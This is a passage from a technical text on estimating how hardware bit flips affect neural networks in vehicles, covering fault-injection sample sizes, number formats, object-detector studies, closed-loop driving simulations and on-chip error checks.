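Other researchers consider single flips sufficient. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, cite studies in which multiple flips spread through programs much as single flips do. The two positions may be compatible, because a second flip in a number that is already wrong may add little, while an error in 32 threads corrupts many numbers at once. Testing with single flips is therefore reasonable for unprotected memory but underestimates the effect of faults in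 logic.

### The number of injections

If a share *p* of faults corrupts the output, the number of independent injections needed to estimate it within a margin *e* is

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²,

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a rate of 2% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.000004, or about 18,800 injections. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

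Rare failures need much larger samples. The next table keeps the margin at a tenth of the rate.

| Corruption rate | Margin (percentage points) | Injections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1,500 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 18,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.02 | 192,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.002 | 1.9 million |

A smaller campaign makes the safety budget less precise. If 1,000 injections produced 30 silent corruptions, the estimate would be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 1.9% and 4.1%. For the camera detector, that range would correspond to 39 to 81 FIT before monitoring and a required coverage of 97.4% to 98.8%.

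The failure rate *p* may be above zero even if a campaign of *n* injections produces no failures. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 injections without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.01% would take 30,000.

These formulas count independent faults. Running 1,000 images with one corrupted weight tests the same fault 1,000 times, which gives a lot of information about that fault but almost none about others. To estimate the rate for weight faults, it is better to test many faults on a modest number of images each.

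Choosing injections more carefully can reduce the number needed. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that flipping the same bit can greatly enlarge one number and shrink another. For each layer and bit position, it groups values that change by similar amounts. It makes most injections in groups that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict, then weights each group's failure rate by how often its values occur so that the heavily sampled groups don't distort the total.

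The team checked TreeFI against an exhaustive campaign of 9.4 million activation faults on ResNet8, a very small image classifier. An earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, and its errors stayed within the one-point margin the team had set. The reduction was smaller for weights, between 6 and 18 times, because their values vary less. TreeFI has so far been tried only on single bit flips in 32-bit floating point, so it speeds up the estimate but does not make the fault model more realistic.

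### The definition of a failure

The same campaign can give very different rates depending on what counts as a failure. Li, Hari and colleagues used four definitions for image classifiers in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. One counts any change in the top answer as a failure. A looser one counts a change only if the new top answer was not among the original top five. The other two count changes of more than 10% or 20% in the confidence score.

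Chai and colleagues count any change in a language model's output, even one word. This definition is useful for comparing models, but it counts a harmless synonym the same as a dangerous instruction. For a car's object detector, a missed pedestrian should count as a failure, but a box that shifts by two pixels should not. The engineer should define failure before the campaign starts and count DUEs separately.

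### Why most faults disappear

Laskar and colleagues tested 30 image classifiers with single bits flipped in their activations, and between 96% and 99% of the faults left the answer unchanged, mainly because most bits matter very little, as in the earlier examples of 0.5 and 1.0. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) works through the arithmetic for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as 32-bit floating point. A flip in the mantissa changes a number by at most half its size. A flip in exponent bit *k*, counting from zero, multiplies the number by 2^(2^*k*) if the bit goes from 0 to 1 and divides it by the same factor if it goes from 1 to 0. After a division, the error cannot exceed the original value.

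In a typical trained weight, the top exponent bit is 0 and the next few are already 1, so the top exponent bit is the only one of the 32 bits that can make the weight enormous when flipped. If every flip of that bit corrupted the output and no other flip did, the corruption rate would be 1/32, or about 3.1%.

The network also absorbs many moderate errors. Each activation is a sum of many products, so a small error in one of them has little effect. Common functions between layers set negative values to zero or keep only the largest value in a small region, which can remove an error completely. A classifier's answer changes only if the error changes which class scores highest.

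Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) describe this mathematically in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*. As an error spreads, each later value receives a weighted sum of many small errors, which approximately follows a bell curve centred on zero. In their model, the size of the error relative to the normal signal stays almost constant from layer to layer, so a small error stays small and a huge one does not fade. The model ignores the functions between layers, so it probably understates how many errors disappear.

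Li and colleagues observed the same divide in 2017, when many researchers still assumed that neural networks tolerated hardware errors well. They simulated faults in an accelerator running four image classifiers. When an error pushed an activation far from its correct value, it changed the classifier's answer more than 80% of the time. In two of the networks, faults in later layers did more harm, while normalization layers, which rescale activations to a common range, reduced the damage from faults in earlier layers.

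Their sample sizes also show why the arithmetic above matters. With 3,000 faults per hardware component, the error bars were 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, so for a component with a corruption rate near 0.1%, the uncertainty is as large as the rate itself.

### Number formats, layers and model size

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the number format affected the results more than the choice of network did. One 32-bit format had a silent corruption rate 260 times that of another because it covered a much wider range of values. Their 2025 summary describes both as floating-point, but the bit counts match the fixed-point formats in its list, one with 21 bits before the binary point and one with 5. With either type of format, a wider range lets a single bit flip create a larger error.

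*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) ranks number formats by the largest error a bit flip can cause. Binary weights are the most resilient, followed by integer weights and then floating-point weights. Many vehicle chips store weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) and multiply them by a scale factor. A flip in the integer can change the weight by no more than about the largest weight in its group. But the scale factor is often a floating-point number, and a flip there can corrupt every weight in the group.

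Differences in number format also explain some contradictions in the literature. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which accuracy collapsed at one flipped bit in ten million and another in which it began to fall only at one in 100,000. Both results were correct, and they differed mainly because the networks converted their values to integers in different ways. A published threshold is therefore of little use to an engineer whose network uses another format.

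In bfloat16, one bit in 16 is the dangerous top exponent bit, so a random flip is about twice as likely to do serious harm as in the 32-bit format. But the network also takes up half as much memory, so it should receive half as many flips. If only the top exponent bit matters, the two effects cancel and the failure rate in FIT stays the same.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer vision systems, have different weak points from convolutional networks, the older type common in image recognition. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* that matrix multiplications were generally more resilient in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. But transformers also use more of the fragile non-linear functions, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In the language models of Chai and colleagues,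 the final layer, which chooses the next word, was the most vulnerable. In one model, more than 18% of the errors that reached this layer's output changed the text. For normalization layers, the figure was generally below 2%.

Comparing models of different sizes at the same bit-flip rate can easily mislead, because a larger model receives more flips. Ko and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, with two Llama language models by the fraction of bits flipped. The language models failed at fractions 100 to 1,000 times lower, and the team concluded that language models can be far more fragile. The table estimates the number of flips in the weights alone, assuming 25 million weights for ResNet-50.

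| Model | Fraction of bits flipped | Flips in the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10^−9 | 0.4 | Essentially unchanged |
| ResNet-50 | 10^−8 | 4 | Some runs collapse |
| ResNet-50 | 10^−7 | 40 | Most runs collapse |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10^−10 | 2 | Some runs collapse |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10^−9 | 20 | Most runs collapse |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10^−10 | 13 | Noticeable loss |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10^−9 | 130 | All runs at chance level |

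The three models look much more alike when failures are counted per flip, and most of the apparent fragility comes from size. Chai and colleagues even found that, within each model family, the larger model was less likely to fail after a single fault. An engineer setting a safety budget needs both the harm per flip and the number of flips expected in the memory, since the failure rate is the product of the two.

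### Three object detectors under 50,000 bit flips

Object detectors are harder to judge than classifiers because one image can contain many objects and a fault may affect only some of them. In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues tested YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on 1,000 images each from COCO, which shows everyday scenes, and KITTI and Lyft, which show traffic. They injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into the 32-bit floating-point activations and weights of the convolutional layers.

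The metric counts a silent corruption for each image in which the fault changes the number of false detections or missed objects without producing NaN or infinity. Runs that produce these values count as DUEs. A detection is correct if it has the right class and the area its box shares with a real object's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

Activation faults silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, depending on the detector and dataset. Weight faults silently corrupted 1.5% to 4.2%, a range that includes the 3.1% expected from the single dangerous bit. DUEs were rare, reaching about 0.9% for activation faults in YOLOv3 and at most about 0.1% elsewhere.

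Silent corruptions were often severe. The table gives averages over the corrupted images, first for activation faults and then for weight faults.

| Detector and dataset | Extra false boxes | Correct detections lost | Image area under false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 / 198 | 42% / 23% | 37% / 40% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 / 59 | 41% / 22% | 63% / 81% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 / 145 | 47% / 21% | 60% / 79% |
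| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 / 7 | 16% / 4% | 0.7% / 1.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 / 0 | 25% / 10% | 1.7% / 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 / 0 | 33% / 30% | 0% / 0% |

YOLOv3 tends to detect many objects that are not there, while Faster R-CNN misses real ones. In a car, false objects might cause needless braking and missed objects a collision, although that also depends on the rest of the driving software. The number of false boxes alone is a poor measure of how serious the errors are, because YOLOv3 produced far fewer of them on KITTI than on COCO, but they were larger and covered more of the image.

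Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, obscures these differences. Evaluators pool the detections from all images and rank them by confidence. At each rank, they plot precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). The score is the area under this curve, averaged over the object classes.

Average precision can greatly exaggerate the effect of a fault because it ranks the boxes from all images in one list. With weight faults on KITTI, YOLOv3's score fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, yet in an example from the same detector and dataset, only 3.2% of the images were corrupted. Suppose a perfect detector finds all 4,000 objects in 1,000 images, and faults then add 60 false boxes to each of 32 images. If these 1,920 false boxes have the highest confidence, they go to the top of the list, and average precision drops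 from 100% to about 68%, even though the detections in the other 968 images are still perfect.

Average precision can also hide a serious problem. Activation faults in Faster R-CNN changed its score on KITTI by less than 0.1 points, but 0.7% of the images were corrupted and lost a third of their correct detections on average. In the example with 4,000 objects, about nine would be missing, which would hardly change the curve even if one of them were a pedestrian.

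The image-wise metric treats one extra box and 300 extra boxes as the same event, and it counts a fault that happens to correct a mistake as a corruption. Qutub and colleagues therefore recommend reading it alongside measures of severity, such as the area that false boxes cover.

### Stuck bits on a video

A single corrupted frame may do little harm if the tracking software ignores it. Qutub and colleagues therefore also tested permanent faults in YOLOv3 on a video of 126 consecutive frames, about four seconds of driving, from the front camera of a Lyft car. They injected 1,000 random faults into the activations and another 1,000 into the weights. Each fault held one exponent bit at 1 for the whole sequence. They did not test the other bits, which had shown no relevant effect, and rescaled the results to all 32 bits.

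They checked each pixel separately to decide whether an error would survive tracking. A false object counted as persistent at a pixel if it had covered that pixel in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. At 30 frames per second, 15 frames last half a second, which is how long they estimated a persistent false target takes to become critical. They also searched within 50 pixels for earlier detections to follow moving objects.

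Persistent false objects appeared with 1.8% of activation faults and 3% of weight faults. They covered more than 15% of the image in 0.9% of activation faults and 2.9% of weight faults. Nearly all the harm from weight faults came from the top exponent bit, which is one bit in 32. When that bit was stuck at 1, the chance of a persistent false object was 96%, which accounts for the 3% overall, and the false objects covered more than 81% of the image on average. Persistent misses were much less likely, but they could remove more than 60% of the area of the objects the detector had found.

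These percentages come from one detector and one short video, so they are only a rough guide to other systems. The test does show that a simple persistence check cannot filter out a false object caused by a stuck weight, because the false object is as steady as a real one.

### Fault-induced mistakes and ordinary mistakes

Networks also make mistakes on healthy hardware, and far more often than hardware faults occur, which raises the question of whether faults deserve special protection. Laskar and colleagues compared these mistakes with those caused by hardware faults in 25 classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, two standard image collections. They grouped the classes by how a self-driving car should react to them. Under this scheme, mistaking a bus for an albatross is safety-critical, but mistaking it for a taxi is not, because the car should brake for both a bus and a taxi.

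Mistakes caused by hardware faults were more erratic than ordinary mistakes, which usually confused similar classes. For example, a fault could make the model classify a man as a mushroom. On ImageNet, about 26% of the fault-induced mistakes were safety-critical, roughly four times the share among ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-100, 37% were safety-critical, 2.3 times the ordinary share.

These percentages describe how severe the mistakes are, not how often they happen. The ImageNet models misclassified about 25% of images without any fault, and roughly 6% of those mistakes were safety-critical, or about 16 in every 1,000 images. An injected fault changed the answer in about 2% of runs, and 26% of those changes were safety-critical, or about 5 in every 1,000 faults. Even in a run with a fault, the model was about three times as likely to make a safety-critical mistake on its own as to make one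 because of the fault, and in normal operation almost no run has a fault.

The comparison still supports protection against faults, but for other reasons. Developers can find ordinary mistakes by testing the model before release, but a hardware fault can make it fail on images it handled correctly in every test. The experiment also left out faults in the model's weights, which can repeat a mistake in every frame. The scheme counts mistaking a flower for a boy as harmless because the car would only be too cautious. This ignores needless emergency braking, which the false objects that YOLOv3 produced would probably cause.

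### Random faults and the worst case

A model's average performance under random bit flips can hide the damage that a few particular flips would cause. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies deliberate attacks on networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements, but it also tests random flips for comparison. In one set of simulated tasks, a robot running the OpenVLA model with INT8 weights succeeded in 88% of 50 attempts. After 300 random flips it succeeded in 80%, and the average over five repetitions was 90%. After three deliberately selected flips it failed every time.

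A physical robot arm with a different model gave a similar result. With no faults, it placed a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 16 of 20 with 100 random weight changes, and in none of 20 with 100 selected ones.

Gao and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the random flips harmless. In another simulated task, success fell from 14 of 24 attempts to 10 of 24 after 300 random flips, but 24 attempts are too few to distinguish a moderate loss from chance. Even if each of the five repetitions used a fresh set of flips, five sets without a collapse would rule out only a collapse rate above 45%, at 95% confidence. The tolerance also depends on the number format used to store the weights. In bfloat16, ten or more random flips were enough to produce NaN.

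Random flips cause fewer failures than selected flips mostly because dangerous bits can be a tiny fraction of the total. A model with seven billion INT8 weights has 56 billion weight bits. If 1,000 of them were each able to make the robot fail, a set of 300 random flips would hit at least one of them about once in 190,000 tries. No practical test campaign would be likely to find them. Even 18,800 random injections without a single failure would be consistent with about nine million dangerous bits. Some failures may also require a particular combination of flips, which random testing is even less likely to produce.

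The average is still the right number to use in the safety budget for independent particle strikes, because the strikes are also random. It is wrong for attacks, because an attacker does not choose bits at random, and it can be wrong for a defective chip. A stuck circuit damages the same part of the calculation on every run, so a car with such a chip has one recurring fault rather than a random mix, and that fault may be harmless or among the worst. For permanent faults, the engineer should therefore report results separately for each layer and bit position, and include the most severe failure observed.

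## Testing whether corrupted outputs cause accidents

A fault-injection campaign on a detector checks only the detector's output. The software that turns this output into driving commands cancels many errors, but some still affect the commands, including a few that look minor in any single frame.

This matters for the safety budget, in which every silent corruption of the camera detector's output counted as dangerous. If only one in ten led to a hazard, the 60 FIT of silent corruption would cause 6 FIT of hazards, and the monitors would need 83% coverage instead of 98.3%. An engineer can claim that reduction only with evidence from closed-loop tests, in which the corrupted outputs steer a vehicle (usually a simulated one) and so change what its cameras record next.

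### Why many errors fade and some do not

Tracking software can make up for a missed detection because it stores each object's position and speed and predicts where it will be in the next frame. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of lidar or radar, often using a Kalman filter, an algorithm that averages a prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. A single badly wrong camera measurement therefore moves the estimate only part of the way toward the wrong value. The controller then smooths the commands. Many vehicles use a PID controller, which calculates each command from the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

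All of this works well against brief errors but badly against steady ones. Suppose a filter moves its estimate of the lane centre a tenth of the way towards each new measurement. A single measurement that is 2 metres off shifts the estimate by 20 centimetres, and the next few frames undo most of that. If every measurement is 50 centimetres off in the same direction, the estimate shifts by 45 centimetres within 22 frames, or about 0.7 seconds at 30 frames per second. A correctly working controller then steers the car to follow this incorrect estimate.

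Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues describe a path error that caused a crash in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*. They tested Learning by Cheating, a research system whose network uses a camera image to predict five waypoints, the points the car should drive through next. During a left turn, a fault in the network's weights misplaced one waypoint. The controller fitted a curve through all five, so the car turned too wide and hit a wall. The fault was in a part of the network that operates only in left turns, so no test on a straight road would have revealed it.

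Whether a corrupted output causes an accident also depends on the driving situation. A second of unwanted acceleration is harmless on an empty road but can cause a collision just after another car has cut in.

### Setting up a closed-loop test

The scenarios should make the car use every part of the network and include moments with little room for error. Most of the experiments described here use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine.

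To find the moments with little room for error, the engineer needs a measure of safety. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a margin

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

where *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop under the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The car is safe while δ is positive, both ahead and to the side. In one of their simulations, a car was travelling at about 120 km/h when another vehicle changed lanes in front of it, and the margin fell from 20 metres to 2. They then corrupted the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. With the original 20 metres in hand, the same error would probably have been harmless.

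A brief fault therefore needs careful timing or a very large number of random start times. A weight fault lasts for the whole drive, so the engineer can load the corrupted weights beforehand. Injecting some weight faults mid-drive is also worthwhile, because a fault present from the start may trigger an alert before the car reaches the difficult part of the route.

The engineer also needs a definition of a hazard, and published definitions differ widely. Jha and colleagues count a hazard when the car comes within 1 metre of an obstacle ahead or strays more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. Schmedding and colleagues use headway time, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. They count a hazard when the headway time falls below a safe value while the car is closing in. With a limit of 2.5 seconds, a car travelling at 56 km/h and closing in would already count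 as a hazard 38 metres behind the next vehicle. Hazard rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

Fault-free runs are needed as a baseline for measuring the effect of faults. Schmedding and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models. It crossed a lane line in 10% of fault-free runs and 23.4% of runs with random faults, an increase of 13.4 percentage points. Attributing all the crossings in the second group to the faults would make their effect look almost twice as large.

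CARLA itself also introduces variation between runs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant differences between runs with identical initial conditions and events, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists concurrency, physics calculations and image rendering among the causes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes a test set from which the researchers discarded the 1% to 5% of cases with inconsistent results. Discarding such cases is a poor remedy here, because a scenario that sometimes fails on healthy hardware may be the one in which a small fault matters most. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests trusting results more when two simulators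 agree, though this doubles the work. The usual remedy is to repeat each test, which *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) treats as unavoidable in CARLA.

Suppose 1% of fault-free runs end in a hazard, and an engineer repeats one fault 20 times. Chance alone would produce at least one hazard in 18% of such sets, so a single hazard is weak evidence that the fault is dangerous. Chance would produce two or more in only 1.7% of sets. If the engineer tests 500 faults this way, about eight harmless ones would still be expected to have two or more hazards by chance, so the engineer should retest every fault that does.

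### Brief faults in the processor

Jha and colleagues built a tool called DriveFI and used it on two commercial-grade driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. In 2,400 simulated motorway drives with DriveAV, they flipped one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen GPU instruction. They did not flip bits in memory because they assumed ECC protects it.

About 1.9% of the faults silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and another 7.35% crashed or froze the software, but none caused a hazard. In some runs the system misclassified an object for up to eight frames in a row (about a second at the tests' 7.5 frames per second) and still recovered. DriveAV handled the deletion of an obstacle from the object list better than Apollo did, because it had a second network that detected only free road space.

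Jha, the study's lead author, later concluded in *Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild* (2021) that random transient faults have an "almost negligible impact" on vehicle safety. Jha also criticised research that treats the machine-learning model as the whole vehicle.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the number of runs suggests. Zero hazards in 2,400 runs puts the hazard rate below about 0.13% per fault, at 95% confidence. But only about 46 of those runs had a corrupted command, and those runs alone are compatible with up to 6% of corrupted commands being hazardous.

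Longer errors did cause hazards. When the team held the throttle at its maximum for 20 to 30 consecutive frames, or roughly three to four seconds, the car sometimes had no time to compensate, and a corrupted weight can last far longer than a few seconds.

### Weight faults that last the whole drive

Schmedding and colleagues tested faults that each flipped two bits of a single 32-bit weight, an error that standard ECC can detect but not repair. They chose some weights at random and others from the 500 or 50 that contribute most to the network's accuracy. The car drove along a curved road in cloudy weather, and no fault-free run produced a hazard.

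| System | Faulty weight | Hazards | Accidents | Driver takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | Random | 5.9% | 5.9% | Not applicable |
| Learning by Cheating | Among the top 500 | 12% | 12% | Not applicable |
| Learning by Cheating | Among the top 50 | 14% | 14% | Not applicable |
| OpenPilot | Random | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| OpenPilot | Among the top 500 | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
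| OpenPilot | Among the top 50 | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

The 5.9% for Learning by Cheating is close to the 6.25% chance that two bits picked at random from 32 include the top exponent bit. A result like this would be expected if nearly every fault involving that bit crashed the car and almost no others did. Learning by Cheating has no safety checks, and every hazard in these three campaigns ended in an accident.

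OpenPilot's checks explain most of the gap between its hazards and its accidents. The most common alert sounds when the planner cannot find a feasible path or speed, and the system then returns control to the driver. This alert appeared in 19.8% of runs with random faults but in only 4.0% of runs with faults in the top 50 weights. It detects wildly wrong outputs, which make planning impossible, but misses wrong paths that are plausible. The paper's counts are not entirely consistent, since its three alert types add up to 8.3% of runs for the top 50 weights, while 18.3% of those runs had a takeover. This discrepancy is too small to account for the fall in planner alerts.

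The low accident rate also depends on a driver who is ready to take over. A driverless car would have to stop or pull over by itself in about a fifth of these cases.

In tests on Learning by Cheating, Ranger, a protection that clips activations to their normal range, cut the accident rate from 100% to zero for two faults in the earlier layers. Two faults in the last layers still caused accidents in 100% and 78% of runs, because a clipped value can be far from the correct value and, in those layers, affects the waypoints almost directly.

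### Searching for dangerous faults

Random injection wastes most of its runs on harmless faults. DriveFI was an early attempt to avoid this. It had 41 ways to corrupt a software module's output, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. Trying each one in every frame of a 2,400-frame scenario would mean simulating 98,400 faults, which would take 615 days.

Jha and colleagues instead fitted a Bayesian network, a model that estimates each variable from the ones that influence it, to data from ordinary and randomly disturbed drives. For every frame of a fault-free drive, the model predicted the margin δ after each fault. They kept only the faults predicted to reduce a positive margin to zero or less. This selected 561 faults across three Apollo scenarios in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of them caused hazards, mostly collisions with a pedestrian. They report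 a 3,690-fold speed-up, but that excludes the 54 hours of simulation needed to check the selected faults. With those hours included, the speed-up is closer to 250-fold.

The dangerous faults clustered in 68 of 7,200 frames, typically when a pedestrian first appeared in the object list, when the car began to brake, or on bends with no other car to follow. This pattern is useful for designing scenarios but less useful for estimating risk, because the team corrupted module outputs directly and had no estimate of how often a hardware fault would produce those particular values.

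In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues searched for harmful faults in the weights. Their framework, STAFI, ran OpenPilot in CARLA. They tested each fault-injection method in 400 simulated drives of up to a minute, with 20 repeats for each combination of four traffic scenarios and five types of misbehaviour (such as unwanted acceleration or steering). Each fault flipped two bits.

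| Faults | Following too closely | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Searched, random moment | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Searched, selected moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the choice of moment. When both were selected, 85.5% of the drives ended in an accident. The first hazard came after 3.6 seconds on average, and after 1.3 seconds for faults that made the car steer right. These times indicate roughly how quickly a monitor would need to act. The search also worked on a newer OpenPilot version with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights, where 35% of drives had a following-distance hazard and 50% had a lane departure, although this test covered just two scenarios.

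The random row is weak evidence that random faults are safe. Its faults flipped only sign bits, so they could never hit the top exponent bit, which causes most of the damage in a random test. That probably explains much of the difference from Schmedding and colleagues, who found hazards in 2.6% of OpenPilot runs with random faults. Even for sign bits, 400 drives without an accident are compatible with a true accident rate of up to 0.75%.

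### Screening every weight before driving

A third approach is to test all the weights using little computation, then run driving tests with only the worst faults. *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called TIARA and applies it to YOLOP, a network that finds lanes, drivable road and objects, in a car with lane-centring assistance.

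The experiment used nine scenarios: a straight road, a winding road and a road with another vehicle cutting in, each in daylight, at night and in rain. The first stage flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights, one at a time. The corrupted network then processed three still images per scenario, and the shift in its estimated lane centre was measured. Faults in 19 layers had no effect, partly because some of those layers serve other tasks, such as object detection. The second stage simulated a 23-second drive with each of the 1,000 most harmful faults for each scenario.

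The controller kept the car in its lane in almost every run. Hegde and colleagues counted two unintended lane changes in daylight, three at night and nine in rain, and concluded that the controller masked 99.1% to 99.8% of the faults. These percentages match 1,000 runs in each condition. If each count covers all three road types, it is out of 3,000 runs, and the masked share is higher.

The lane-centring tests were too lenient to establish a vehicle-level resilience of over 99% against the worst faults the network can suffer. The car moved at 12 km/h, which leaves plenty of time to correct a bad steering command, and the team expects more failures at higher speeds. Staying in lane was also an easy criterion to meet. At night with another vehicle cutting in, 66% of the faults raised the peak lateral acceleration to more than 1.5 times its fault-free value.

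The screening may also miss dangerous faults, because three still images may easily miss an error that appears only on a particular bend. Only 1,000 of the 7.9 million faults, about 0.01%, went on to the second stage. To check the rest, the team drove with 200 faults that had shown a small effect on the still images and 200 from the layers that had shown none, and the car behaved much as it did without a fault. But a sample of 200 cannot rule out that 1% of the faults are dangerous, which would be 79,000 faults.

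Still, TIARA took only about 6,650 hours, nearly all of it in the first stage. The team estimates that driving with every fault in all nine scenarios would take at least 264,000 hours, or 30 years, on one machine.

### Tests on the vehicle's own hardware

A simulation on a workstation does not reproduce the timing of the car's computer, and a late result can matter as much as a wrong one. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on the real embedded computer while a simulator supplies the camera images and moves the virtual car. Hegde and colleagues repeated ten of their faults this way, running YOLOP on an Nvidia Jetson board. The five high-impact faults caused two lane changes, as they had in simulation, and the five low-impact faults caused none. Ten faults are enough to show that the simulation is not badly wrong, but too few to confirm a failure rate.

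Preparing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, trained a language model to do it. The model takes an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, and writes a test program that should reproduce the fault's effect on the drive. They trained it on 600 combinations of scenario and fault and tested it on 200 others. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control, 96% of the generated programs compiled and 93% of those ran to completion, so about 89% were usable, compared with 55% for a model without this training.

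The generated tests were compared with hand-built tests on Jetson boards to see whether the generated ones were realistic. The next table shows the share of drives the car completed when the system lost 10% of its camera frames.

| Manoeuvre | Hand-built tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Sharp turn | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| Overtaking | 54.6% | 62.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the generated tests make overtaking look almost eight points safer than it is. Yuan and Kurdahi say they aim to preserve the ranking, not the exact rates. They report that the rankings also agree for bit flips in the processor, where errors in the control software did the most harm. An engineer could therefore use generated tests to find the manoeuvres that need attention, then measure their failure rates with direct injection.

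Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparation time falls from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type, a factor of 72. The total time falls by a smaller factor because the drives take as long as before. A campaign with 20 fault types and 1,000 drives would shrink from 440 hours to 203, of which the drives take 200.

### Combining random and searched faults

Finding a dangerous fault by search proves that one exists. If two flipped bits reliably steer a car out of its lane, then tracking and control smoothing do not absorb every fault. But the search cannot show how often those bits flip, because it selects them for their effect. STAFI's 76% is the share of drives that went wrong with a deliberately chosen fault, so using it in a failure-rate calculation would be a serious mistake.

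Together, random flips and a search for dangerous bits can set upper and lower limits on the true rate. For example, a network with 186 million weight bits, about the size of OpenPilot's, might have single-bit weight faults at a rate of 2,000 FIT, as in the earlier budget. If 3,000 random flips cause no hazards beyond the baseline, the dangerous share is probably below 0.1%, which gives an upper limit of 2 FIT. If a search also finds 1,000 bits that each cause a hazard when flipped, they make up about 0.0005% of the weight bits, so the rate is at least 0.01 FIT. Lowering the upper limit to the 1 FIT allotment would take about 6,000 random flips with no hazards beyond the baseline.

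The search can also show where to sample. Suppose it suggests that most hazardous flips are in one bit position, which holds 1/32 of all bits. The engineer tests 500 random flips there, and 100 of them cause hazards. Another 3,000 random flips across the remaining positions cause none. Hazardous flips in the suspect position therefore make up 20% × 1/32, or about 0.63%, of all flips, and those in the other positions add at most 0.10%. The hazard rate is then between 12.5 and 14.4 FIT, before allowing for sampling error in the 20%. The monitors would need to catch 92% to 93% of these hazardous faults.

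For brief faults, the engineer also has to include the chance that the fault occurs during a critical frame. About 1% of frames in DriveFI's scenarios were critical, so a one-frame error at a random time would usually miss them. A weight fault persists, so it is still there when a critical frame arrives. This is the main reason DriveFI's finding that transient processor faults caused no accidents does not apply to corrupted weights.

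Searched faults are also a hard test for monitors. OpenPilot's planner alert sounded much less often for faults in the most important weights than for random ones, and a monitor tuned on random flips may have the same weakness. A monitor's coverage should therefore be reported separately for random and searched faults. If it catches 99% of the harmful random faults but only 60% of the searched ones, the 99% should be used in the failure budget for particle strikes, while the 60% is a reason for concern that the monitor could miss many harmful faults in defective chips.

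## Monitors in the chip and checks on its arithmetic

Monitors inside the chip can catch a rare dangerous flip as easily as a harmless one. Many react within nanoseconds, which uses almost none of the 200 milliseconds available for detection in the earlier example. Their main drawback is cost. The surest way to check a circuit is to build a second one, which is expensive for something as large as a neural-network accelerator. Cheaper checks use the network's own arithmetic.

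### Parity and error-correcting memory

The simplest check on stored data is parity. The memory adds one bit to each group of bits so that the number of 1s is even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, and the memory reports an error at the next read. Parity cannot identify which bit flipped, and it misses two flips because the number is then even again.

Most ECC memory uses a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting (SEC-DED) code. The code uses several parity checks, each over a different selection of bits, and the combination of failed checks identifies the flipped bit. A small version has four data bits, A to D, and four check bits, one per check.

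| Data bit | Checks that include it |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 and 4 |
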